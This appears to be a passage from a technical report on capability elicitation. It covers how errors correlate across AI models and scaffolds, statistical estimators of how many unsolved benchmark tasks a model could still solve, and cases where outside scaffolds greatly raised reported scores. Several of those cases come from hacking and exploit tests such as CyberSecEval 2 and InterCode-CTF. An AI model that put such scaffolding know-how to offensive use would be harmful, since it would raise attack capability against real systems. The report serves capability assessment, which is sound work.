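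Programs from different tools failed on the same inputs only a little less often than programs from the same tool. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, the two failed on exactly the same inputs in 34 of 52 same-tool pairs (65%) and 87 of 158 different-tool pairs (55%). Most of the faulty programs contained the same geometrical mistake about the smallest circle that encloses three points. If unrelated organisations have AI assistants write parts of their scaffolds, those scaffolds could share faults in a similar way.

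These experiments are less discouraging for an assessor who wants the best result than for an engineer who relies on a majority vote. Six of the human programs and 27 of the AI programs had no failures, and in elicitation, one team that avoids the mistake the others share is enough to show what the model can do.

### Errors that AI models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions in one dataset, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions in another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in the first dataset and 60% in the second. Random guessing among the wrong answers would have produced 13% and 33%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even after controlling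 for company and architecture. If the same is true of elicitation teams, the strongest ones may be the most alike.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much independent information a panel of judges provides. Nine models from seven families judged the logical relation between pairs of sentences in 1,000 items, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The judges' errors had a mean correlation of 0.391, which makes the nine worth 2.18 independent votes. The first five were worth 1.96. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items and its best member on 71.8%. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

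An assessor might hope to calculate how often everyone fails from correlations of this kind. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that this is impossible for three or more members. A small example with four tasks and three teams shows why (own construction):

| Task | Teams that fail, case A | Teams that fail, case B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 and 3 | 1 and 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 and 3 |
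| 3 | 2 | 2 and 3 |
| 4 | 3 | none |

In both cases, each team fails two tasks and each pair of teams shares one failure, so the correlation between any two teams is zero. But every team fails one particular task in case A, while case B has no such task.

The gap also occurs in practice. All 67 of Chen's models failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. Statistical models fitted to the correlations between pairs of these models predicted that all 67 would fail only 2.1% to 2.3% of the problems. The observed rate is imprecise because it rests on only 17 problems (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%), but the excess over the predicted rate was larger in bigger groups of models.

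Chen attributes it to a small share of problems that defeat everyone for a common reason. Suppose 5% of tasks defeat every team, and each team independently fails 30% of the rest. Nine teams would then all fail on about 5% of tasks, although the correlation between any two teams is only about 0.10 (own calculation). A low average correlation therefore does not rule out a group of tasks that every team fails.

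The task format also affects whether models all miss the same questions. Chen found no multiple-choice science question that every model missed. When he removed the answer options from 79 of the questions, there were ten that every model missed. Agent tasks resemble the questions without options, since an agent has no list of answers to guess from.

Kim and colleagues, Kohli and Chen all compared different models, whereas elicitation teams work on the same one. Applying these findings to the nine scaffolds is therefore an analogy, and it could be wrong in either direction. Nine scaffolds around one model have more in common than nine models do, but an all-or-nothing difference, such as whether a scaffold has a debugger, can separate two teams more sharply than a difference in training separates two models. An assessor also cannot simply substitute 0.391 for r, because 0.391 describes errors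 across items, while r describes total scores across groups of teams.

### One model under several scaffolds

Studies that vary the scaffold are closer to the assessor's problem, and they find much more difference between teams than the analogy suggests. The largest is by Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*. Their main dataset has 29,923 runs from nine benchmarks, covering 54 models and 13 scaffolds. They define *inter-scaffold reliability* as the extent to which two scaffolds, tested with the same models on the same tasks, rank those models alike. With t tasks it is

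(M + A/t) / (M + A/t + S + R/t)

Here M is the variance between models, A is the variance from models doing unusually well or badly on particular tasks, S is the variance from models suiting particular scaffolds, and R is the remaining variance. The result ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, a test of using websites, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing scientific results. Most of the benchmarks had only two scaffolds and none had more than three, so the estimates are rough. The 95% interval is 0.004 to 0.577 for Online-Mind2Web and 0.631 to 0.947 for CORE-Bench Hard.

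*When Agents Fail* (2026) also reports that changing the scaffold can reverse the ranking of models within a benchmark. Where this happens, scaffolds have large effects, and several teams supply more information than they would if their scores were strongly correlated. But high reliability is not evidence that the shared loss is small. If every scaffold handled one model badly in the same way, that model would score low everywhere, and the formula would count the loss in M as a real difference between models.

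Hardy and colleagues also found that scaffolds often change which tasks a model solves without raising its total score. They estimated an 84% probability that success on particular tasks varies more between scaffolds than between models. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* ran three models under three scaffolds on 642 tasks, and the scaffold explained 0.3% of the variance in whether a run succeeded. This is consistent with a small effect on total scores. It corresponds to a standard deviation of at most 2.7 points in the total score (own calculation), compared with 6.6 points for the nine Terminal-Bench scaffolds.

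Two teams with similar totals may have solved rather different tasks. *Pairing Matters* (2026) ran coding models under six scaffolds each. GLM-4.7-F solved 62 tasks under at least one scaffold, but only 15 of them under all six. Qwen3-Coder solved 79 under at least one and 5 under all six.

Luck accounts for some of that difference, since a single scaffold also gets different results from one run to the next. The *KISS Sorcar* agent solved 39 Terminal-Bench tasks in all five attempts and 70 in at least one, a ratio of 56%. The ratios for the six scaffolds are 24% and 6% (own calculation). The tests and models differ, but luck alone seems unlikely to explain so large a gap.

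Scaffolds that share an origin overlap more in the tasks they solve. *Harness-S* (2026) compared nine related scaffolds on one small model and 149 tasks. Each solved between 11 and 15 tasks that the basic scaffold had failed. Together they solved 29 such tasks, about twice as many as the best one alone. Across pairs of scaffolds, an average of 62% of the tasks that one added were also added by the other.

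The reasons for failure also differ between scaffolds. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) tested three scaffolds with two models on 50 tasks. Pass rates differed by no more than 8 points, but each scaffold had its own pattern of failures, which recurred with both models. *ProbeAgent* (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 5 under four scaffolds, and four of the six pairs of scaffolds shared no group of similar failures. This comparison is weak evidence because one scaffold ran out of time in 46% of its runs and the others in 12% to 13%.

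None of these studies measures the loss that all scaffolds share. They show that the loss specific to each scaffold can be large, especially on individual tasks, which is evidence against very high values of r. But the shared loss can also be large, as GPT-6 Astra's 37-point loss under the Standard harness on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

### The nine scores under four correlations

Because no one has measured r for the nine Opus 4.6 scaffolds, an assessor should repeat the calculation for several values. The following table does so (own calculation). Its last two columns give the chance that an unrelated team, whose shared tools come from a fresh draw, would beat the current best:

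| r | Effective number, average | Effective number, best | Standard deviation of the shared part (points) | Chance of beating 79.8 | Chance of beating 75.3, without ForgeCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 9% | 15% |
| 0.3 | 2.6 | 5.8 | 4.4 | 16% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 6.8 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 13.5 | 31% | 35% |

The effective numbers are for nine teams. The chances are calculated assuming that both parts of the score are normally distributed and that the assessor has no earlier information about how well other sets of tools would do. They also account for the uncertainty in estimating the spread from eight or nine scores. At r = 0.8, these assumptions give the unrelated team a 9% chance of scoring above 100%, so that row is only a rough guide.

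A tenth team that shares the tools of the nine has the 9% chance of a new best score and the 0.44-point expected gain calculated earlier, whatever r is. An unrelated team has a higher expected gain, 1.0 points at r = 0.3 and 1.7 at r = 0.5. It also has a higher chance of a new best because its score is less predictable. It is no better on average, since its tools are as likely to be worse than those of the nine as better.

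## Estimating how many unsolved tasks the model could solve

A total score does not show which tasks a team solved. If, for example, the leading Opus 4.6 scaffold fails 18 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks and other scaffolds for the same model solve ten of those 18, the model can solve at least ten more tasks than the leading scaffold did. This conclusion requires no assumptions about how scores are distributed. To find such tasks, the assessor needs a table with a row for each team and a column for each task. The assessor can also use this table to estimate roughly how many of the tasks that no team solved the model could solve.

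### The union score

The union score counts every task that any team solved, so it can be close to 100% even when no single agent's score is. Simon Willison's *Terminal Bench 2.0 — Analysis* (2026) examines the leaderboard's public records for 27 submissions, which used various models and made a total of 123 attempts at each task. The best submission averaged 77.3%, but together the submissions solved 88 of the 89 tasks. The unsolved task was compiling the game Doom for a MIPS processor, and 109 of the 123 attempts at it ran out of time.

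These records also cast doubt on the earlier figure of 96.6% as the highest possible score on the unrepaired test. That figure assumed that nothing could pass three defective tasks, but in Willison's data they have 3, 6 and 6 passes. Either a valid solution could pass these tasks, or the passes were invalid. A single false pass by any team adds a task to the union, so an assessor should read those 15 records before counting the tasks as solved.

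The number of tasks solved by at least one of several models can be higher than the number any one of them could solve. With Opus 4.6 alone, the *KISS Sorcar* agent solved 70 tasks at least once in five attempts. ForgeCode averaged 71 per run, so the nine scaffolds together must have solved at least 71 different tasks if its successes are valid. An assessor could calculate the exact total from the public records.

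To solve every task that at least one team solved, a single agent needs enough budget to try every team's approach and a way to recognise the right answer. An attacker can often tell whether an exploit worked, but an agent repairing software usually cannot see the hidden tests, so it may produce a correct repair and submit a different one. Whether all of these tasks count towards the model's ceiling therefore depends on the stated budget and on whether the agent can check its own work.

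*ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports an early example from the first public ARC-AGI-1 competition, held in 2020. The test consists of puzzles with coloured grids. The best entry scored 20%, but an ensemble of all the entries could reach 49%. The union, the share of puzzles solved by at least one entry, may have been higher, because the test limits the number of answers per puzzle and the ensemble had to choose among its members' answers. No single submission that relied on the same brute-force search ever scored above 40%. The 2020 entries were separate programs with no shared model, so the case shows how far a union can exceed the best single score, but not how much one model can gain.

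### Estimating the remainder from two teams

Ecologists count fish by catching some, marking them, releasing them and catching a second batch. If a quarter of the second batch carries marks, the first batch was probably about a quarter of the population. With tasks in place of fish, write A and B for the numbers that two teams solve and M for the number that both solve. The Lincoln-Petersen estimate of the number of solvable tasks is

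A × B / M

In an invented example, a test has 50 tasks. One team solved 30 and another solved 24, including 18 that the first team also solved. The first team therefore solved 75% of the second team's tasks. If it also solved 75% of all the tasks the model could solve, there are 30/0.75 = 40 such tasks. Together, the teams solved 36, so about four of the 14 unsolved tasks are solvable and ten are not.

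*Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage from Longitudinal Set Intersections* (Paris, Paris and Baumann, 2026) traces the method to Petersen in 1896 and Lincoln in 1930. In 1951, Chapman corrected its bias with the formula (A + 1)(B + 1)/(M + 1) − 1, which gives 39.8 for the invented example. The formula also gives a finite but unreliable answer when the two teams share no tasks.

The estimate requires that, among solvable tasks, one team's success on a task be independent of the other's. Paris and colleagues show that one sample can be biased to any degree if the other is drawn uniformly at random from the population. But no elicitation team solves a random selection of the solvable tasks, because every team tends to solve the easy ones.

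The method can still give the right answer. Chollet and colleagues report that two people who attempted the original private set of 100 ARC tasks scored 97% and 98%, and together solved every task. They must therefore have both solved 95 of the tasks, which gives an estimate of 97 × 98/95, or 100.1 (own calculation). But the two left no hard tasks unsolved, so there were none for the method to miss.

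### Estimates from more than two teams

With several teams, the tasks that only one or two of them solved carry most of the information about what remains. Suppose two more teams attempt the invented 50-task test and the results are as follows:

| Solved by exactly | 1 team | 2 teams | 3 teams | 4 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks (invented) | 8 | 8 | 10 | 12 |

The union is 38. Eight tasks have a single solver, so on average each team solved two tasks that the other three did not. A fifth team of the same kind should add no more than about two. This follows the reasoning of Good and Turing, who estimated the chance that the next observation would be of a new type. If Q₁ is the number of tasks with exactly one solver and n is the number of teams, the next team's expected contribution is at most about

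Q₁ / n

The rule requires only that the teams be exchangeable, so it holds even if some tasks are much harder than others and the teams tend to fail on the same tasks.

To estimate the total remainder, the statistician Anne Chao derived a lower bound that also uses Q₂, the number of tasks with exactly two solvers:

(n − 1)/n × Q₁² / (2Q₂)

In the invented example, the formula gives 3/4 × 64/16 = 3, which brings the number of solvable tasks to at least 41. To see why this is a lower bound, let p be the chance that a team solves a given task, and let p differ between tasks. The expected number of solvable tasks that all n teams miss is the sum of (1 − p)ⁿ over all solvable tasks. The expected values of Q₁ and Q₂ are similar sums containing p and p². By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the expected remainder is at least the value the formula gives when Q₁ and Q₂ are replaced by their expected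 values. The two are equal if every solvable task is equally hard, and the expected remainder is larger if difficulty varies. The bound assumes that the teams succeed independently once p is fixed, and sampling error can push a calculated value above the true remainder.

Good and Toulmin's formula predicts what a second batch of the same size would add. It grew out of a question about butterflies, according to *Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2016). In the early 1940s, after two years of trapping in Malaya, the naturalist Corbet had caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times, 24 four times, and so on. He asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. Good and Toulmin's formula alternately adds and subtracts these counts (118 − 74 + 44 − 24 and so on), which gives an estimate of 75.

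The same sum for the invented tasks is 8 − 8 + 10 − 12, or −2, which is impossible for a count. Each task that all four teams solved subtracts one from the sum, although it gives no information about the hard tasks. The formula works well when most species are seen rarely, but on a benchmark, most teams may solve most of the solvable tasks. With so few teams, Chao's bound and the Q₁/n rule are safer.

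### A failed estimate on SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has enough public results to test these methods. In Liu and colleagues' data, the two leading systems each solved 396 of the 500 tasks. They had 378 of these in common, so each solved 18 that the other did not, and together they solved 414. Lincoln-Petersen gives 396 × 396/378, or 414.9 solvable tasks. Chapman's version gives the same figure to one decimal place, as does Chao's bound, which equals Lincoln-Petersen for two teams with equal scores (own calculation). Taken as an estimate, this leaves at most one more solvable task among the 86 that both systems failed.

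Other systems solved many more. The next table subtracts the number of tasks that nobody solved from 500 (own calculation):

| Systems counted, from the top | Solved by all | Solved by at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 378 | 414 |
| 5 | 334 | 440 |
| 10 | 285 | 449 |
| 20 | 250 | 459 |
| 50 | 146 | 465 |
| 134 | 0 to 2 | 468 to 470 |

The last row is a range because Liu and colleagues give 468 as the number of tasks that some systems solved and others failed. That count excludes any tasks that all 134 systems solved, and there can be at most two of those because the weakest system solved only two tasks.

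Other systems solved at least 54 of the 86 tasks that neither of the two leading systems solved. Liu and colleagues conclude that there is little complementarity to exploit, since the top ten systems together solved 449 tasks, only a modest gain on 396. That conclusion is reasonable for someone choosing a system, but an estimate of one remaining solvable task is a serious error when there were at least 54. The systems ran different models, so the 54 tasks do not measure any one model's headroom, but they do show how the estimator behaves when the true remainder is large.

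The cause is the overlap between the two leaders. Each solved 95.5% of what the other solved, so the formula implies that each found 95.5% of all solvable tasks. But the overlap is that high because both solved the same easier tasks. Liu and colleagues measure this with a *nesting coefficient*, the share of the weaker system's solved tasks that the stronger one also solves. Among the 16 systems that solved at least 370 tasks, the median is 0.935. If each system had solved a random selection of the 500 tasks, the median would be 0.774.

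Dividing the stronger system's score by the nesting coefficient gives the Lincoln-Petersen estimate. The following table does this with the median figures for four groups of systems (own calculation for the estimates):

| Tasks solved by each system | Nesting | Expected from scores alone | Lincoln-Petersen estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100–199 | 0.712 | 0.370 | 260 |
| 200–299 | 0.828 | 0.530 | 320 |
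| 300–369 | 0.913 | 0.708 | 388 |
| 370 or more | 0.935 | 0.774 | 414 |

The estimated number of solvable tasks rises with the strength of the teams, and in each group it is not far above the number those teams had already solved. Part of the rise may be real, because the weaker systems often ran weaker models that could solve fewer tasks under any scaffold. But if the method is applied to a strong model with mediocre scaffolds, an estimate this close to the number already solved would wrongly suggest that the model could solve few more tasks.

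Shared methods increase overlap just as uneven difficulty does, so they cause the same error. The Q₁/n rule does better because it only limits the expected gain from one more equal system. Based on the two leaders, a third equal system should be expected to add at most 18 tasks. The next three systems together added 26.

### Allowing for uneven difficulty

A natural remedy is to give each task its own chance p of being solved, and let p vary between tasks according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The leaders' results are enough to fit its two parameters. The next table compares the forecasts with the actual unions (own calculation):

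| Number of systems | Actual union | Equal difficulty (Lincoln-Petersen) | Uneven difficulty (beta) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 440 | 415 | 431 |
| 10 | 449 | 415 | 442 |
| 20 | 459 | 415 | 450 |
| 50 | 465 | 415 | 459 |
| 134 | 468 to 470 | 415 | 467 |

The improvement is large, given that both forecasts use the same two systems. The close match in the last row is partly a coincidence. The model assumes all 134 systems are as strong as the leaders, but most were far weaker, and stronger systems would probably have solved more tasks. In the first four rows, the forecast is still six to nine tasks too low, perhaps because the two leaders are more alike than other pairs of systems.

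The beta model cannot be used to estimate how many tasks are ultimately solvable, because it assumes that every task has some chance of success. Its forecast keeps rising towards 500 as systems are added, even if some tasks are broken. The Lincoln-Petersen forecast stops at 415. Both models exactly fit the results of the two leading systems: 378 tasks solved by both systems, 36 by only one and 86 by neither. Those results are therefore compatible with any number of solvable tasks from 414 to 500, and the estimate depends on which model the assessor chooses.

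*Multiple Systems Estimation for Sparse Capture Data* (Chan, Silverman and Vincent, 2019) describes the difficulty in general terms. It estimates the number of human trafficking victims from the overlap between lists kept by different agencies, and it lets membership of one list depend on membership of another. With t lists there are 2ᵗ possible patterns of membership. Victims who appear on no list are not observed, so the data supply only 2ᵗ − 1 counts for a model with 2ᵗ parameters, and at least one parameter has to come from an assumption.

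For the two leaders on SWE-bench, the missing parameter is how strongly their results depend on each other. If at least 54 of their shared failures were solvable, the odds that one leader solved a solvable task were at least 63 times higher when the other had solved it (own calculation). Lincoln-Petersen assumes that the odds are the same either way, which is a ratio of 1. The two leaders' results alone give no reason to prefer a ratio of 1 to a ratio of 63.

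Chan and colleagues make the problem solvable by allowing dependence between pairs of lists and setting all higher-order terms to zero. Even then, a model for nine teams would need 46 parameters, and Terminal-Bench has only 89 tasks spread over 511 observable patterns (own calculation). Setting the higher-order terms to zero is also a poor assumption for benchmarks, because the assessor is worried about tasks that every team fails for the same reason.

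Similar methods have been used to estimate the size of the web. In 1998 Lawrence and Giles estimated the number of indexable pages from the overlap between six search engines. They warned that their figure was a lower bound because engines tend to find the same pages. As Paris and colleagues recount, Dobra and Fienberg reanalysed the data in 2004 with a model in which some pages are easier to find than others, and their estimate was about 2.5 times the original. Software engineers have used the same methods to estimate how many defects several reviewers of a program have missed, and how many bugs remain after fuzzing (running a program on automatically generated inputs). These estimates can also be too low, because subtle defects are hard for every reviewer to see.

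### Different methods or more attempts

The union of solved tasks grows when teams have methods that suit different tasks, but it also grows when a single method succeeds on some attempts and fails on others. In a hypothetical test with two tasks, two teams each solve one task per run on average. If each team has a 50% chance on each task, two runs together solve 1.5 tasks on average, whether they come from the same team or different teams. If instead one team always solves only the first task and the other always solves only the second, one run from each team solves both tasks, but repeated runs by one team still solve only one.

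To separate the two effects, the assessor should compare one run from each of n teams with n runs by a single team. On average, the n different teams solve at least as many tasks as n runs by a team picked from them at random. If team i solves a task with chance pᵢ, all n teams miss it with probability

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

This product cannot exceed the average of (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, the chance that the randomly picked team misses the task n times, because a geometric mean never exceeds an arithmetic mean. The two are equal only if every team has the same chance of missing the task, so any difference in the expected unions comes from differences between the teams.

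The nine Opus 4.6 scaffolds each had five attempts per task, so the fair comparison is with 45 attempts by one scaffold. *KISS Sorcar* reports five attempts by a single scaffold, which solved 39 tasks every time, never solved 19, and averaged 62.2%. A beta model fits these figures well and predicts that the scaffold would solve about 75 tasks at least once in ten attempts and 81 in 45. But if the 19 unsolved tasks are impossible for this scaffold, the total stays at 70 however often it tries (own calculation). If the nine teams together solved 80 tasks, the scaffolds could therefore differ greatly or not at all.

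More attempts would narrow that range, and the assessor needs them only on the 19 unsolved tasks. Forty more attempts at each would cost about $680 at *KISS Sorcar*'s mean price (own calculation), though unsuccessful attempts may cost more than average. In Willison's data, attempts that ended in an error averaged 25 minutes, compared with seven for those that passed.

There is some evidence that success depends on method as well as luck. On 15 of the Terminal-Bench tasks, Willison found submissions that succeeded on every attempt and others that never did. These submissions also used different models, so the difference can't be attributed to the scaffold alone. *When Agents Fail* ran four scaffolds repeatedly on the same core models, and results of that kind would allow a direct comparison of scaffolds.

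### Five scaffolds said to share GPT-4o

The published analysis closest to the assessor's problem is in *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a system that designs scaffolds automatically. It compares five leading open-source agents, which it says all ran OpenAI's GPT-4o, on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task version of the test. The best agent solved 147 tasks, while 184 were solved by at least one agent and 52 by all five. The paper concludes that the difference of 37 tasks between the best agent and all five combined, or 12 percentage points, looks like a limit of the model under the best scaffold but is within the model's reach under another.

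The figure of 147 needs checking before anyone relies on it. It amounts to 49%, and the ten best Lite submissions in the data of Liu and colleagues, with any model, averaged 54.3%. It would be surprising if GPT-4o, which dates from May 2024, came that close, so the entry may have run a stronger model or several models. The other four agents each missed between 65 and 82 of the 184 tasks, so they solved between 102 and 119 (own calculation). Without the 147 entry, the best GPT-4o score would be 119, and the published figures do not show how many tasks were solved by at least one of the other four agents.

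If the five results are sound, they help check any estimate of how many unsolved tasks the model could solve. If the agents succeed independently and every solvable task is equally hard, their scores and the number of tasks solved by at least one agent imply about 185 solvable tasks, only one more than the agents had already solved. But the same assumptions predict that all five agents would solve between 16 and 22 tasks in common, and they shared 52 (own calculation). Because the assumptions so badly underestimate how many tasks all five agents solved, there is no reason to trust the resulting estimate of how many solvable tasks they all missed.

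Hao and colleagues report no repeated runs of a single agent, so luck may account for some of the 37 tasks, though probably not all. All five agents solved only 28% of the tasks that at least one of them solved. In *KISS Sorcar*, which made five attempts with one scaffold, the equivalent share was twice as high, although the tests and models differ.

### How far beyond the sample a forecast can reach

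Orlitsky and colleagues proved a limit on how far an assessor can forecast the results of more teams or attempts. From n observations, a suitably smoothed version of Good and Toulmin's formula can predict the number of new types in a further t × n observations, as long as t grows no faster than the logarithm of n. No method can do fundamentally better for every possible distribution. The theorem doesn't specify the constant that multiplies the logarithm. If it is one, t is about 2.2 for nine teams (the natural logarithm of nine), so their results might support a forecast for about 20 more teams (own calculation), but not for an unlimited number.

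An estimate of the final total must also assume the smallest chance of success that counts. A task that the model solves once in a hundred attempts has a 64% chance of going unsolved in 45 attempts, and the model would need 299 attempts for a 95% chance of solving it at least once (own calculation). Whether such a task counts as solvable depends on the budget. In an extreme example, Chollet and colleagues estimate that a method which has GPT-4o write candidate programs could reach 85% on ARC-AGI-1 if it generated about 100 million programs per task, at a cost of millions of dollars for 100 tasks. The same method had scored 42% or 43% on an ordinary budget.

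*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) applies the smoothed formula far past its proven range to estimate language models' unseen abilities. The researchers asked models to name mathematical theorems, 20 at a time, in 30,000 separate queries. They checked each name against reference sites, merged duplicates, and counted how often each theorem appeared. ChatGPT-4o named 702 different theorems, and they estimated that it knew 1,189.

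That estimate extrapolates to 100 times as many observations as the sample of 600,000, and the natural logarithm of the sample size is about 13. For these values, the error guarantee of Orlitsky and colleagues is weaker than the one an assessor would get by always guessing half the maximum possible number of new theorems (own calculation, ignoring the theorem's constant). The estimate could still be accurate, since the guarantee covers the worst possible distribution, but the theory provides no assurance that it is.

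The results for other models are a stronger reason for caution. Li and colleagues estimate that Claude 3.7 Sonnet knows 201 theorems and that a small LLaMA model, with 3 billion parameters, knows 1,331. The small model is very unlikely to know more mathematics. The method more likely measures how varied a model's answers are under one fixed prompt. If so, the estimate is the total the model would eventually reach with that prompt, and a different prompt could raise it without any change in the model.

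### Testing a random sample of the unsolved tasks

An assessor can avoid most of these assumptions by choosing some of the unsolved tasks at random and working on them much harder than any team did, with longer time limits, new tools and hundreds of attempts. The share solved this way estimates the share of all the unsolved tasks that the model could solve with the same effort. Because the selection is random, the original teams' shared methods and the tasks' differences in difficulty do not bias the estimate. Paris and colleagues rely on the same property when they show that one uniform sample is enough to estimate a biased crawler's coverage.

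Suppose an assessor draws 15 of the 51 SWE-bench Verified tasks that none of the top ten systems solved, and solves four of them through intensive work with one model. The estimate for all 51 is then about 14, with a 95% interval from 6 to 26 (own calculation). The interval is wide, but it covers only sampling error, whereas the range from 415 to 500 came from the choice of model. The remaining tasks may still be solvable by a method nobody thought of, so the result is a lower bound on what the model could do.

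## How often outside researchers have beaten reported scores

After a model has been public for a while, outside researchers have had time to run it on the same tests, and their results show how far the first scores fell short. In one case, an outside team raised the score twentyfold. But such a comparison measures a model's remaining capability only if both teams ran the same model on the same tasks, and to show the effect of better methods, their budgets must also have been similar. Most of the well-known cases fail at least one of these conditions.

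### Two early cases from hacking tests

Petrov and Volkov cite two tests on which follow-up work far exceeded the reported scores. On CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests that Meta published in April 2024, scores rose from 5% to 100% and from 24% to 76%. On InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 hacking challenges at high-school level, the score rose from 40% to 92%. Only the 5% to 100% comparison uses the same model for both scores.

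Meta had models answer immediately, with no written reasoning. Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, published results from Naptime, a scaffold that let the model reason at length, gave it a debugger and other tools, and allowed up to 20 tries. GPT-4 Turbo's average score on the buffer-overflow tests rose from 0.05 to 1.00, the maximum. Meta reported 0.16 for GPT-4 Turbo on the memory-corruption tests, so the 24% must belong to a model that Glazunov and Brand did not rerun.

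They also ran Meta's original prompt several times, which separates the effect of the scaffold from the effect of extra tries:

| GPT-4 Turbo's average score | Meta's prompt, 1 try | Meta's prompt, 20 tries | Naptime, 1 try | Naptime, 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Memory corruption, repaired tests | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

The scaffold accounts for most of the gain on the buffer overflow tests. The published memory-corruption score of 0.76 overstates the gain there, because some of those tests had an unintended easy solution. When Glazunov and Brand removed it, Naptime's score fell to 0.55. They had also added a more sensitive crash detector, which alone raised the one-try score with Meta's prompt from 0.12 to 0.26 on the repaired tests.

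An assessor who relied on extra tries with Meta's prompt would have underestimated the model. On the repaired memory-corruption tests, the score was 0.32 after both ten and 20 tries, which looks like a limit, but the same model reached 0.55 under Naptime. On buffer overflow, where the model's ceiling was 1.00, Glazunov and Brand expected scores with Meta's prompt to level off at around 0.50, because all the solutions produced with it had earned only partial credit.

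The 40% and 95% scores on InterCode-CTF came from different models. The 40% came from GPT-4, in a 2023 paper that predates GPT-4o. The 95%, from *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), came from an agent that used GPT-4o with a second model, o1-preview, for planning. Turtayev and colleagues also reran the original scaffold with GPT-4o, which solved 26 of 85 challenges (30%) with one try each and 43 (50%) with ten. Their best agent that used only GPT-4o solved 79 with five tries, which they report as 92%. This is still a large gain for one model, and extra tries explain less than half of it.

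Turtayev and colleagues dropped 15 of the 100 challenges, mostly because they depended on internet resources that were no longer available. This alone raised the percentages, since the 40 challenges GPT-4 solved made up 47% of the remaining 85. The model may also have seen some answers in training. When the researchers told an agent to submit flags without working on the challenges, it got nine right, although seven of those looked easy. They could not determine how much of the dataset the models had seen, but they believe the gains are real.

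Petrov and Volkov also removed features one at a time from their best agent, which had solved 81 challenges. It solved 73 without a feature that forces the model's output into a fixed format, 78 without the planning step, and 77 with ten turns per challenge instead of 30. The most valuable feature was therefore a mundane one that kept the agent from garbling its commands and answers. They reported that the whole effort took five weeks.

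### Cases from 2025 and 2026

MathArena, a group that tests models on recent contests, had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write 32 solutions to each problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and pick the best. Human graders scored the chosen solutions at 31.6%. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, report that the same model solved five of the six problems with their scaffold, which has the model write a proof, improve it, check it line by line, correct the errors it finds and check again. The scaffold accepts a proof only after it passes five checks in a row.

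Huang and Yang give their result as about 85.7%. Five out of six problems is 83.3%, and 85.7% would be 36 of the Olympiad's 42 points (own calculation), so the figure may include partial credit for the sixth problem. The scaffold also raised xAI's Grok-4 from 21.4% and GPT-5 from 38.1% to five problems each. Three models whose scores had differed by up to 17 percentage points under one method therefore solved the same number of problems under another.

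A second contest gives stronger evidence because Huang and Yang did not run the test. MathArena ran their scaffold with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students, which took place after Huang and Yang published their code. The model scored 94.5% with the scaffold, compared with 57.7% alone.

ARC-AGI-2 is the harder successor to the coloured-grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize (2025) verified that a scaffold by the company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%. The cost per task rose about 38-fold (own calculation), from $0.81 to $31. Poetiq reported a similar result with Claude Opus 4.5 at about $60 per task. Without the scaffold, that model had scored 37.6% at $2.20 per task.

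On Terminal-Bench, all eight other scaffolds running Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher than Anthropic's own Claude Code, although defective tasks explain much of Claude Code's low score.

Developers sometimes have a better method than outside researchers. GPT-6 Astra's higher score on ARC-AGI-3 depended on context management that OpenAI had designed, and OpenAI knew something about its model that a tester using common tools would have missed.

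The table sets these cases side by side. The buffer-overflow scores in the first row are averages that include partial credit:

| Model and test | First score | Later score | Time between | What changed | Budgets matched? | Tasks matched? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, buffer overflow | 5% | 100% | 2 months | Reasoning, tools, 10 tries | No | Yes |
| GPT-4 Turbo, memory corruption | 16% | 76% | 2 months | Reasoning, tools, 20 tries, crash detector | No | Partly |
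| GPT-4o, InterCode-CTF | 30% | 92% | About 5 weeks | Output format, tools, prompts, 5 tries | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Olympiad | 31.6% | 5 of 6 problems | Weeks | Repeated checking and correction | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, university contest | 57.7% | 94.5% | Not stated | Repeated checking and correction | No | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Pro, ARC-AGI-2 | 31% | 54% | Weeks | Repeated refinement | No | Yes |
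| Claude Opus 4.6, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 58.0% | 75.3% (Capy) | Not stated | Another organisation's scaffold | Time limits only | Yes, some defective |
| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% | 99.9% | Same day | Developer's context management | Later run cheaper | Yes |

In the cases where the time is known, outside researchers beat the reported score within about two months. So an assessor who reports a score before release should expect any easy improvement to appear soon afterwards.

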